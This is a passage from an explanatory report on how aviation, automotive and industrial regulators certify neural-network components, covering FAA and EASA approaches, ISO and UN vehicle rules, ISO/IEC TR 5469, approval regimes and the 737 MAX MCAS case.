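The committee has not kept to its timetable. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. It seems not to have been published by early December, so applicants still have to work from a draft that may change. The delay also affects EASA, which wanted the standard in time to support its own rulemaking. Worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning should follow the standard in June 2027.

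### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has not written an equivalent of EASA's concept papers. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) starts from existing rules, which require aircraft equipment to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard but do not specify how it must work inside. A network can in principle comply, but this is difficult to show because the usual methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the design.

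The roadmap distinguishes between *learned* AI, which the designer trains and then freezes, and *learning* AI, which continues to change in operation. The FAA intends to approve learned systems first. If the traffic detector kept adjusting its weights in flight, the tests done before approval would apply only to an earlier version. Two aircraft built with identical detectors might also respond differently to the same glider a month later.

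Some developers would like to update trained models periodically without repeating the whole certification. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation told a 2025 conference panel that manufacturers might one day do this, according to Evans, but that regulators and industry still had to define how.

For each new application, the FAA and the applicant record their agreement in an *issue paper*. It sets out a question that existing guidance does not answer and how the applicant will show compliance. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA also planned a policy statement telling applicants to disclose any use of AI early, and that the agency would be directly involved in such projects.

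### The Collins cruise-altitude adviser

Collins Aerospace took a small neural network through this process. The network recommends the best cruising altitude to the pilot, which conventional software could already do, but with a lot of computation. Collins chose this modest function to test the certification process, and worked with the FAA for more than a year. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, told the same panel that the company was not trying to create a new capability.

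The function is at level D. A poor recommendation would probably waste some fuel, and the pilot decides whether to follow it. Collins and the FAA could therefore focus on the new kinds of evidence without putting anyone at much risk.

Collins began with a white paper for the FAA. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, list its main contents:

- The design of the network, its purpose and its operational design domain.
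- The training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure, with its tools and settings.
- Test results showing that the trained network was accurate and reliable enough and met the requirements for an advisory function.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness requirements, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording the method. The issue paper applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which are minimum standards for particular types of equipment. It does not by itself approve a product for installation.

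The Collins case is good evidence that the FAA can assess a neural network without new legislation. It is much weaker evidence about harder cases, because level D let Collins avoid the checks that cause the most trouble for networks, such as structural coverage. The earlier algorithm also let Collins calculate the right answer for any input, and no such algorithm exists for a camera image that may contain a glider.

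### Development process or measured performance?

The FAA's main concern about the draft joint standard is that it concentrates on how developers build a model instead of on the model they finally install. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six properties that it wants applicants to measure. The right-hand column below gives invented requirements for a cruise-altitude adviser:

| Property | Meaning | Possible requirement |
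|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the data | Within 500 feet of the conventional algorithm |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its intended conditions | No recommendation if the aircraft's weight is outside the trained range |
| Expected error | Likely error when the model is in use | Average error below 200 feet on new flights |
| Confidence | How certain the estimates are statistically | 95 per cent confidence in the error figure |
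| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | At most 2,000 feet for a 1 per cent change in weight |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Examples for every combination of weight and temperature band |

A company could document every dataset and training run perfectly and still produce a network that misses gliders. The FAA's approach of measuring the finished network would be more likely to reveal this than reviewing those records. Ford also wants regulators to judge a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether a network or ordinary code performs it.

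But the measurements depend on data from the development process. If every glider in the test set appears against a blue sky, the network may score well on all six properties and still miss gliders against cloud. The test results would not reveal the gap, but someone who examined how the company collected the images might notice it. Data completeness is on the FAA's list partly for this reason, but completeness is easier to check for weights and temperatures than for images.

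The FAA's preference for measurement is also unusual for an aviation authority, since these authorities judge conventional software mainly by how it was developed. Measurement is a realistic alternative only at level D and perhaps level C, so it does not provide a way to exceed the joint standard's limit.

In practice, the FAA and EASA ask for much of the same evidence. Collins had to describe its training process to the FAA, and EASA requires measurements of performance, generalisation and robustness. They disagree mainly about which evidence should count most. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that, because of this disagreement, manufacturers might have to certify the same component twice, and that the cost could make some products uneconomic. They want EASA and the FAA to accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement. Until that happens, they advise companies to design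 learned components to meet whichever authority's requirement is stricter.

People also disagree about how much new regulation is needed. Ford sees no need to reinvent assurance. A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. Ford's view fits the cruise-altitude adviser well. The report's recommendation seems more appropriate for the applications it considered, including autonomous flight control and collision avoidance.

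### No lower level for part of a larger system

Aircraft designers can sometimes develop a part to a lower assurance level than the function it serves, if an independent part would prevent its failure from causing harm. EASA does not allow this inside the machine learning constituent. If the traffic detector's constituent is at level C, the developer cannot treat the network as level D on the grounds that level C code filters its output. The FAA likewise did not lower the Collins network's level for being one software component among others, though it could only have lowered it from D to E, the level for functions with no effect on safety.

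EASA says it is cautious because of the lack of experience with learned components. There is also a technical reason for caution, since a lower assurance level makes sense only if engineers know how a component can fail and whether its backup might fail at the same time. They know little about either for neural networks.

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues had argued that their airport-sign detector could meet level D. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), they proposed adding a second, dissimilar network to reach level C. This approach depends on knowing how often both networks would miss the same sign. Suppose each network misses 1 sign in 100. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same sign once in 10,000. But if a third of each network's misses happened because low sun hid the sign from both, they would fail together about once in 300. Using different network designs would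 not help with signs the camera could not show clearly.

The authorities' position does not fit easily with runtime assurance. Under ASTM F3269, the verified monitor and fallback must meet the full assurance level, but the complex function they guard need not. EASA's restriction concerns parts inside the constituent, so a monitor outside it might still justify a lower level for the constituent as a whole. Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret EASA's position more strictly, saying that a learned component gets no reduction simply because it belongs to a larger system. An applicant who wanted credit for a monitor would probably have to negotiate it as part of the project.

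Proposed Issue 3 may create an exception. According to mefby, EASA would allow a one-level reduction for a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall, if an EASA governance board agreed. The exception would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and no system could go below a fixed minimum. If EASA adopts this, a collision-warning system that normally needs level B might qualify for level C. The applicant would first have to demonstrate the safety benefit, perhaps by running the system in the background on real flights, which EASA also proposes to allow.

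### The approvals expected in 2025

Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in September 2025 that several manufacturers had applied to EASA, and that they expected the first formal approvals by the end of the year. Daedalean seemed closest to approval. It was seeking approval from EASA and the FAA together for two camera-based traffic detectors, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters, both at level C.

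Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave the expected date as early 2025. By June 2025, the two authorities had completed two of their four audits and the expected date had moved to the end of the year, according to AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025). AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* put the start of the third audit in summer 2025 and noted that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. In August 2025, the drone manufacturer Destinus announced that it would buy Daedalean and use the technology in unmanned aircraft for civil and military customers.

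There seems to be no public report that EASA or the FAA has approved either detector since then. In September 2026, EASA (2026) described its recent work on AI to Asian and Pacific regulators, listing guidance, research and proposed rules but no approved product. EASA may have granted an approval without publicity, although Daedalean would have had good reason to announce what its chief executive expected to be a world first. Until an authority completes such a project, outsiders cannot know how much evidence is enough for a camera-based network at level C.

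## What do road-vehicle and industrial standards require of learned components?

The car industry has set no limit like the one in aviation's draft standard, which covers learned components only up to level C. Car standards let designers place the strictest requirements on a conventional component alongside the network, and new UN rules require the driving system to be assessed as a whole. A separate scheme for industrial machinery classifies AI components by what they do and how well engineers can check them.

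### Four standards for one car

The example car might fail to brake for a pedestrian because a faulty memory chip changed one of the network's weights. It might also fail because of low sun, with every chip and every line of code working as designed. Different standards cover these cases:

| Standard | Question it answers | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2011, revised 2018) | What if the electronics or software malfunction? | A memory fault changes a weight |
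| ISO 21448 (2022) | What if nothing malfunctions and the car still causes harm? | The network misses a pedestrian in low sun |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | How should developers specify, train and test a learned component? | The training images include few wheelchair users |
| UL 4600 (2020) | Is the whole safety case for a driverless vehicle complete and convincing? | Nobody considered what the car does if a passenger opens a door |

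Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and C3 means that fewer than 90 per cent of drivers or other road users could usually avoid the harm. The standard uses a table to convert these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management (QM).

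Suppose the car's automatic braking fails in town. The result could be fatal (S3), and the car is often in town (E4). If an attentive driver would normally brake in time (C2), the total is 9, which is ASIL C. Without a driver, controllability becomes C3 and the requirement rises to ASIL D, even though the braking system is the same.

ISO 26262 does not forbid neural networks, but its software methods assume that people wrote the code from requirements. Salay and Czarnecki found that many of these methods therefore don't work when there is no specification or nobody can read the implementation. The standard also does little to prevent missed detections, because it addresses malfunctions, and a network that misses a person in low sun has usually computed exactly what its weights specify.

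ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF, which concerns harm from an inadequate design or from misuse that the designers could have foreseen. Uber's one-second braking delay would fall under it, since the software did what its designers intended. Engineers look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun, that expose a weakness in the design. They then improve the design or exclude the condition from the operational design domain, and keep testing in varied conditions to find unknown hazards. They can stop when they have evidence that the remaining risk is below a limit, which they must set and justify themselves.

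Engineers can derive a test target from that limit. Suppose a developer accepts one severe injury from missed pedestrians per 100 million hours. If 1 in 100 missed pedestrians is in the car's path, 1 in 5 of those cannot get out of the way, and half of the resulting collisions cause severe injury, then 1 miss in 1,000 causes severe injury. The network may therefore miss a pedestrian once in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours without a miss would support that figure, compared with 300 million hours to measure the injury rate directly. The size of this reduction depends on the three fractions, and each needs its own evidence. If 1 missed pedestrian in 10 is in the car's path instead of 1 in 100, the test has to be ten times as long.

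### What ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 add

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that ISO can issue sooner than a full standard. Developers derive measurable requirements for the learned component from the car's safety requirements. "Do not hit pedestrians" might become "detect a standing adult within 40 metres in at least one of any three successive images". They then use that requirement to set requirements for the data, such as enough images of adults at each distance and in each kind of light. Developers also have to check the dataset, analyse why the component gives wrong outputs, assess the training tools, plan how to monitor the component on the road, and combine the results into an assurance argument.

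Much of this resembles EASA's learning assurance, without the ceiling. ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify an acceptable error rate for each ASIL, so a developer who follows every step still has to argue that the result is good enough for ASIL D. The document helps an assessor find gaps in that argument, such as a lighting condition with no test images, but it does not remove the limits on testing and proof.

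UL 4600, from the US standards organisation UL, sets requirements for the safety case itself. It consists largely of topics that the safety case for a vehicle without a human driver must address, including training data, maintenance, passengers and other road users. Developers can choose their own techniques, and for many topics they may explain why the topic does not apply, but they cannot leave out a required topic without explanation. The list can alert designers to hazards they had not thought of, but only those that someone else has already identified. Developers also have to define *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case is still true on the road. If the safety case claims that the car detects crossing pedestrians at 40 metres, the indicator might be how often it fails to detect one until it is closer than that.

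### ASIL decomposition

ISO 26262 lets engineers split a strict requirement between two parts of a system. For ASIL D there are three permitted splits: C and A, B and B, or D and QM. If D counts as 4, C as 3, B as 2, A as 1 and QM as 0, each split adds up to 4. The split between D and QM is the most useful for a learned component. For the example car, it works as follows:

1. The engineers set the safety goal, which is that the car must not hit an obstacle in its path. The hazard analysis makes this ASIL D.
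2. They write two redundant requirements, each of which would achieve the goal if its component met it. The learned planner must choose paths that avoid obstacles. The monitor must brake whenever the gap falls to the stopping distance.
3. They assign ASIL D to the monitor and QM to the planner. The standard writes these as D(D) and QM(D), with the original level in brackets.
4. They show that the planner and the monitor are sufficiently independent. If they cannot, both parts have to meet ASIL D.
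5. They put the parts together and test the combination to ASIL D. The limits on random hardware failures also stay as they were before the split.

The carmaker can then use a planner of any size, and retrain it, without showing that the network itself meets an ASIL. This is the Simplex arrangement described in the terms of a car standard. The monitor has to achieve the safety goal by itself, so a good planner does not make up for a weak monitor.

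Step 4 is usually the hardest. ISO 26262 distinguishes *freedom from interference*, in which a fault in one part cannot spread to the other, from *independence*, which also rules out a shared cause that makes both fail. Partitioned memory and protected processor time can provide freedom from interference, but not independence if the planner and the monitor rely on the same camera or the same learned pedestrian detector. The monitor needs its own way of detecting obstacles, built to ASIL D, and in practice that favours simple geometric methods such as the lidar detector in Perception Simplex.

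A developer who has two networks and no verified monitor might want to split the requirement into B and B. Each network would need evidence for ASIL B, which is still difficult, and the developer would have to show that the two networks do not miss the same pedestrians. As with the airport-sign networks, different designs would not help if low sun hid a pedestrian from both.

Decomposition also leaves two problems unsolved. Needless braking by the monitor is a separate hazard with its own ASIL, and the planner cannot prevent it because the monitor overrides the planner. A QM rating under ISO 26262 also does not exempt the planner from ISO 21448. If the planner often swerves towards the next lane in heavy rain, and the monitor checks only the gap ahead, the developer still has to deal with the swerving.

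### The UN rules of June 2026

Carmakers follow these standards largely because customers, courts and authorities expect them to, while UN vehicle regulations can become law. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted two sets of rules with matching technical content. Both cover automated driving systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, including those that sometimes hand control back to a person.

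UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is a template, and each country can decide whether to turn it into national law. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records that 12 parties voted for it, including the EU, China, Japan and the United States, and three abstained.

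UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, but the treaty procedure for Regulation No. 185 takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, so no car could yet have an approval under it in early December 2026.

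The rules have four main parts:

- **Safety management system.** The manufacturer needs processes for managing safety from development to the end of the car's life, including its suppliers' work, and auditors check them.
- **Safety case.** The manufacturer has to show that no unreasonable risk remains.
- **Testing.** The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The manufacturer has to show that its simulator is credible, and the authority may run tests of its own.
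- **Monitoring after release.** The manufacturer watches how the system performs, investigates dangerous events and reports them. The car has to record safety-related data.

The EU introduced a safety management system and in-service reporting for automated vehicles in 2022, so European manufacturers already have some experience with this approach.

The requirements for the driving itself are short and general. For example, the automated driving system (ADS) must detect and respond to relevant objects, and "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", as quoted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* by the law firm Sidley. Sidley notes that the global technical regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements and mandates no technology. Japan's representative told the World Forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and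 monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

### A competent and careful driver

The general standard requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most manufacturers selling cars in the United States, supported the GTR but objected that this comparison has no defined baseline and no agreed way to show that a system meets it.

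The objection is fair, and crash statistics will not resolve the question, because nobody has good mileage figures for careful drivers alone. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that summarises UN vehicle documents, the draft guidance on the rules lets the manufacturer choose whether to compare the system with a reference driver, assess its behaviour directly or combine the two, without favouring any of these approaches.

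A reference driver gives some tests a definite pass mark. Suppose a careful driver takes 1.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared. At 15 metres per second, that driver stops in 18 + 15 = 33 metres. The car should therefore be able to stop for a person who steps into the road 35 metres ahead, whereas even a careful driver might hit someone who steps out at 25 metres. But this tests only one kind of emergency, and a careful driver might also have slowed down earlier after seeing a child near the kerb, which is much harder to write as a formula.

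The manufacturer also has to decide how many situations to test. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft GTR required coverage of "reasonably foreseeable" situations without indicating how many are enough, which in its view creates an infinite test space. A proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, suggests judging coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills involved, the type of scenario and the rules of the road. According to the proposal, none of these is enough alone. An assessor could use all four to look for gaps in the testing, but they don't set the number of situations a manufacturer must test.

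The list of things a vehicle should avoid is also open to dispute. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed that the definition of "other road user" should include animals. UNECE records that the draft already listed animal behaviours alongside those of pedestrians and cyclists, and that some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The experts put off the decision.

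### Do the UN rules distinguish learned from conventional software?

The draft Global Technical Regulation (GTR) seems to set no separate requirements for learned components. Its requirements concern the driving system as a whole, and the group that will revise them has been told to keep them technology-neutral. The draft did contain a statement on the use of AI, which the industry associations CLEPA and OICA asked to have clarified in December 2025. In October 2026 Japan proposed discussing whether systems built around one end-to-end network need specific requirements, which suggests that none exist yet.

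Technology-neutral rules can still be harder for some technologies to meet. Another proposal for the guidance concerns collisions during the manufacturer's road tests or the authority's tests. The manufacturer would have to find the root cause and, if the system contributed, provide evidence that it had dealt with the causes before approval. In a modular car, engineers might find that the detector registered the pedestrian but the planner did not respond to the detection. They could correct the planner and test it separately. With an end-to-end network, they might know only that the network did not stop the car. They could add similar scenes to the training data and show that the new version stops in those scenes, but this would not identify the cause. Japan's paper lists this difficulty, along with limited visibility into the network's decisions and trouble reproducing them.

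The UN's and the law firms' summaries of the two texts mention no specific requirement for training data. A manufacturer would probably describe its data in the safety case, with ISO/PAS 8800 as a guide. An assessor could ask for more, but it is uncertain whether every assessor will. The draft guidance covers test scenarios, simulators and the choice of test participants in some detail, so it gives assessors more help in judging how a manufacturer tested a network than how it trained one. The guidance adds no new obligations, and it could be adopted in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

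A separate UN group is drafting a reference document on AI in vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft covers a component's specification, training, data management, verification and operation, and describes ways to manage the risks at each stage. An earlier working paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, listed 23 risks, including black-box behaviour, distribution shift and insufficient test coverage, and matched each with ISO/PAS 8800 or other guidance. The group has until June 2027 to finish. The practices in the document are only illustrations, so a manufacturer could ignore it and still comply with Regulation No. 185.

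### When the manufacturer retrains the network

A car approved with one version of a network may later receive another. An older UN rule, Regulation No. 156, requires manufacturers to track software versions, determine whether an update affects anything an authority has approved, and go back to the authority if it does. In a discussion recorded in FIA's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' representative agreed that a new version of approval-relevant AI software needs approval. That effectively rules out a network that keeps learning on the road, since each change would be a new version.

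It is less clear how large a change must be before the authority reviews the system again. Retraining may alter every weight and leave the car's behaviour almost the same, or it may fix one fault and introduce another, so the number of changed weights is not a useful threshold. A sensible threshold would depend on behaviour, for example on whether the new version fails any scenario that the old one passed. The revision group's work list includes "system updates and thresholds", so the new rules do not fully settle this question.

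In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed instead that authorities assess the manufacturer's AI management system, covering its data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. If that system was sound, authorities would not have to approve every model update or write AI-specific tests for each product. Manufacturers could then correct faults quickly, which matters if thousands of vehicles share the same weakness. But authorities would rely on the manufacturer's own tests to catch regressions. Canada has asked the UN's AI group to add regression to its description of the risks, along with "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses an ability while learning something new. The Dutch proposal would be safer if authorities also ran their own unannounced scenarios on a sample of updates.

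### What monitoring can detect

Monitoring after release has to make up for much of what nobody can establish beforehand. Crashes are too rare to give early warning, so manufacturers also want measures of near misses. The European Commission tested two such measures on a dataset of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that the measure would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time.

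That is useful for finding risky driving across a fleet, but it can miss failures of learned components because the car calculates these distances from its own perception. If the network misses a pedestrian and the car passes half a metre away, the record may show an empty road and no near miss. A monitor with its own lidar or a person who later reviewed the video could record the event, but an indicator based only on the network's output repeats the network's mistakes.

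The reporting thresholds may create the opposite problem by producing so many trivial reports that the important ones are harder to find. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that the draft's "medical attention" threshold could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that modern cars may need towing after minor damage to a sensor.

### The industrial scheme in ISO/IEC TR 5469

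Factories and process plants use IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, from which ISO 26262 developed. Its current software part, from 2010, says little about AI. It does advise against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above. *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a technical report from 2024, offers a more careful approach. It classifies an AI component in two ways. The first is how the system uses it:

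| Usage level | Role of the AI component |
|---|---|
| A1 | Belongs to the safety-related system and can make its decisions |
| A2 | Belongs to the safety-related system but cannot make its decisions, for example because it only runs diagnostics |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the system but does not run in it |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Lies outside the safety function and cannot affect it |

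The other is how far existing safety standards apply to the technology. Engineers can develop and check a Class I component with those standards alone. For Class II, the standards are not enough, but known additional methods can fill the gaps. For Class III, nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods.

Under this scheme, a component does not need special treatment merely because it is learned. For example, a decision tree with six branches that stops a robot arm according to the arm's speed and distance from a person performs the safety function, so its usage level is A1. The tree is Class I because engineers can read each branch and test it against a requirement, even though an algorithm chose the thresholds from data.

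Suppose a neural network controls the heating of a chemical reactor, and a separate verified device cuts off the heat at a fixed temperature. The device performs the safety function, and the network is outside it. The network is still usage level C, because a bad one will overheat the reactor and trigger the device more often. The network could be Class II or III without making the cut-off device any harder to verify.

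How often the device has to act still matters. Suppose it fails on 1 demand in 200, within the range for safety integrity level 2. If the network overheats the reactor once in five years, the network and the device fail together about once in 1,000 years. If a retrained network overheats it once a year, they fail together about once in 200 years, even though the device is unchanged. Above one demand a year, IEC 61508 limits the device's dangerous failures per hour rather than its failures per demand. The plant operator therefore needs some evidence of how often the network misbehaves. The Simplex proof does not require this evidence because it assumes that the fallback always works.

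The hardest case is a network that uses a camera to detect hands near a circular saw and stops the blade when it finds one. Nothing else performs the safety function, so the usage level is A1. In an ordinary workshop, with gloves, sawdust and changing light, the network is probably Class III, because nobody can fully specify what a hand looks like or show that the network detects every one. The technical report has no adequate set of methods to recommend for this case. The designer could keep the lighting constant and require bright gloves of one colour, which might bring the network into Class II for a modest safety level. But a simple colour detector might then be enough, and it would be much easier to verify.

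These classifications involve judgement, so two assessors could disagree about the boundary between Class II and Class III, and that boundary moves as methods improve. The ACAS Xu networks would have been hard to place in Class II before anyone could prove properties of networks that size. Engineers can now prove such properties in seconds, at least the ones they know how to write down.

### From technical report to technical specification

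*ISO/IEC TR 5469* is a technical report, so it contains no requirements to comply with. ISO and IEC have been turning it into a technical specification, *ISO/IEC TS 22440*, which can contain requirements. They planned three parts, with requirements in the first, guidance on applying them in the second and worked examples in the third. The specification was still in draft in 2025, and the details may have changed since.

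The change matters most for Class II. The technical report lets a developer choose additional methods and explain why they are enough, while a specification can state what the developer has to show. The specification will not supply missing methods, so a Class III component that performs a safety function alone will remain difficult to justify. A technical specification also has less standing than an international standard, and it becomes binding only if a law, a contract or another standard refers to it.

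### Rules for the component or for the whole system

ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 mainly guide engineers' work on individual components, while UL 4600 and the UN rules concern whether the whole vehicle is safe. A supplier that makes only a pedestrian detector can follow the component rules before anyone has built the car, and an assessor can point to a specific missing test. But component rules depend on how engineers build the system. Much of ISO 26262's software advice assumes written designs, and ISO/PAS 8800's advice on deriving requirements for a detector is harder to apply when one network does everything from camera to steering.

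Rules about outcomes work better for new designs. "Do not cause a collision" applies equally to a written rule, a modular system and an end-to-end network, and it would also have applied to Uber's braking delay. But no manufacturer can drive far enough before release to measure its vehicles' death rate, so the authority still has to examine the manufacturer's processes. Outcome-based rules therefore contain many requirements for audits and management systems.

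The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers the outcome requirements too vague to enforce and the process requirements too prescriptive, since the draft's rules on simulators extended to the qualifications of individual employees. It also argues that a good process does not guarantee a minimum level of safety, and it would prefer objective, scenario-based tests. Its criticisms of both kinds of requirement have merit, but the tests it wants are not ready. The Alliance itself quotes the US road-safety regulator as saying that the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist".

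Fixed tests also work poorly for learned components. If the regulator publishes 500 scenarios, a developer can train the network on them until it passes them all, and passing will be little evidence of how it handles other scenarios. Developers can also tune hand-written software to a test, but training does this automatically. The authority's freedom to choose its own scenarios, including ones outside the operational design domain, is therefore one of the more valuable parts of the UN rules. Defining those scenarios more precisely, as the Alliance requests, would weaken that freedom.

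The most convincing evidence for a learned component would show that it meets both outcome and component requirements. Checking outcomes can show that the component requirements were wrong, as Uber's were for crossing pedestrians, and checking the component can uncover problems too rare to have affected outcomes yet, such as a lack of training images at dusk. The UN rules make outcome requirements compulsory in countries that apply them, but leave most of the component evidence to the manufacturer's safety case.

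Britain has raised the idea of changing the UN rules so that an authority could approve a driving system separately from the car, as it already can for lamps and tyres. A supplier would then not have to repeat the whole assessment for each model. Britain acknowledges in its paper that the requirements would be hard to split, that suppliers might withhold information from carmakers, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A driving system is also less self-contained than a tyre, because its safety depends on the car's brakes and the position of its sensors.

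Britain has also found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. The group revising the rules was due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026, with topics including end-to-end systems and software updates. Its final proposals are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

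## Who decides that the evidence is sufficient?

A carmaker that wants to sell the example car in Germany first needs approval from a government authority. In the United States, the same company can declare that the car meets federal standards and start selling it, and the government steps in later if something goes wrong. The evidence could be identical in both countries. What differs is who writes the criteria, who examines the evidence and who can say no:

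| Arrangement | Who writes the criteria | Who examines the evidence | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type approval (cars in Europe and Japan) | Governments, largely through the UN | A government authority, often with a test laboratory it has appointed | The authority, before sale |
| Self-certification (cars in the United States) | NHTSA | The manufacturer | NHTSA, through a recall after sale |
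| Delegation (aircraft in the United States) | The FAA | Often the manufacturer's own staff, acting for the FAA | The FAA, before or after approval |
| Third-party assessment (some machinery in the EU) | EU lawmakers, with details from standards committees | A *notified body*, usually a private testing company that a government has designated | The notified body, before sale |
| State permits (driverless cars in California) | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | The DMV | The DMV, at any time |
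| Lawsuits and prosecutions | Lawmakers and earlier courts | A judge or jury, with expert witnesses | The court, after someone has been hurt |

A driverless taxi in San Francisco comes under three of these at once: federal self-certification, state permits and the courts.

### Before sale or after it

In type approval, the authority or its laboratory tests a representative vehicle, and the manufacturer must then build every car to match. The authority can refuse approval before the public is at risk. But the manufacturer usually pays the laboratory and can choose which EU country's authority to apply to, because the others have to accept the result. European authorities approved millions of Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and cut emissions mainly during the test. Researchers and regulators in the United States exposed this in 2015. Since 2020 the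 European Commission has had the power to test approved cars itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

American carmakers certify their own cars under a law from 1966. NHTSA writes standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, and buys some cars to test whether they comply. If a car violates a standard or has a safety defect, NHTSA can order a recall, although manufacturers start most recalls themselves. NHTSA wrote these standards for cars with human drivers, so a car can meet all of them without anyone outside the company having examined how well its software drives.

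The National Academies note that aircraft developers generally involve the FAA early, while carmakers tend to deal with NHTSA near the end of development. Their committee wants manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used, instead of investigators finding out from accidents. It also suggests something like the review boards that must approve research on human subjects before it begins.

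A good argument for the American approach is that Waymo could build its driving record only by driving, so a regulator that demanded the record in advance would have made it impossible to collect. However, the same approach let Uber test its cars in Arizona with a one-second braking delay that no one outside the company had to approve.

### How the 737 MAX passed certification

An airliner needs FAA approval before it can carry passengers, but the FAA has too few engineers to examine every part. Congress therefore allows the agency to authorise a unit inside the manufacturer to make some of the findings needed for approval. The unit's engineers answer to the FAA for those findings, but the manufacturer pays them. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had around 45.

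Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 with larger engines, which it had to mount further forward and higher than on earlier 737s. When the nose was high relative to the oncoming air, the engine housings produced extra lift, and the nose rose more easily than the rules allow. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

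MCAS was conventional code, and engineers could trace it to written requirements. In its first version, it acted only in sharp turns at high speed, when the aircraft had both a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and a high g-force. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. A false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could then activate it. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

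Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", the grade below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about three seconds. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without reproducing the other effects of a failed sensor. A real failure would also shake the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings at the same time. MCAS could also activate again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

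The classification determined how much protection the design needed. Suppose a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in a million flight hours. If MCAS relied on one sensor, it would wrongly activate at the same rate. That is ten times better than the usual target for a major failure but 1,000 times worse than the target for a catastrophic one. A fleet of 400 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, would have about one such activation a year. If the computer compared both sensors and switched MCAS off when they disagreed, a wrongful activation would require both to fail in the same way at once, which would happen about once in 10¹² hours if they failed independently.

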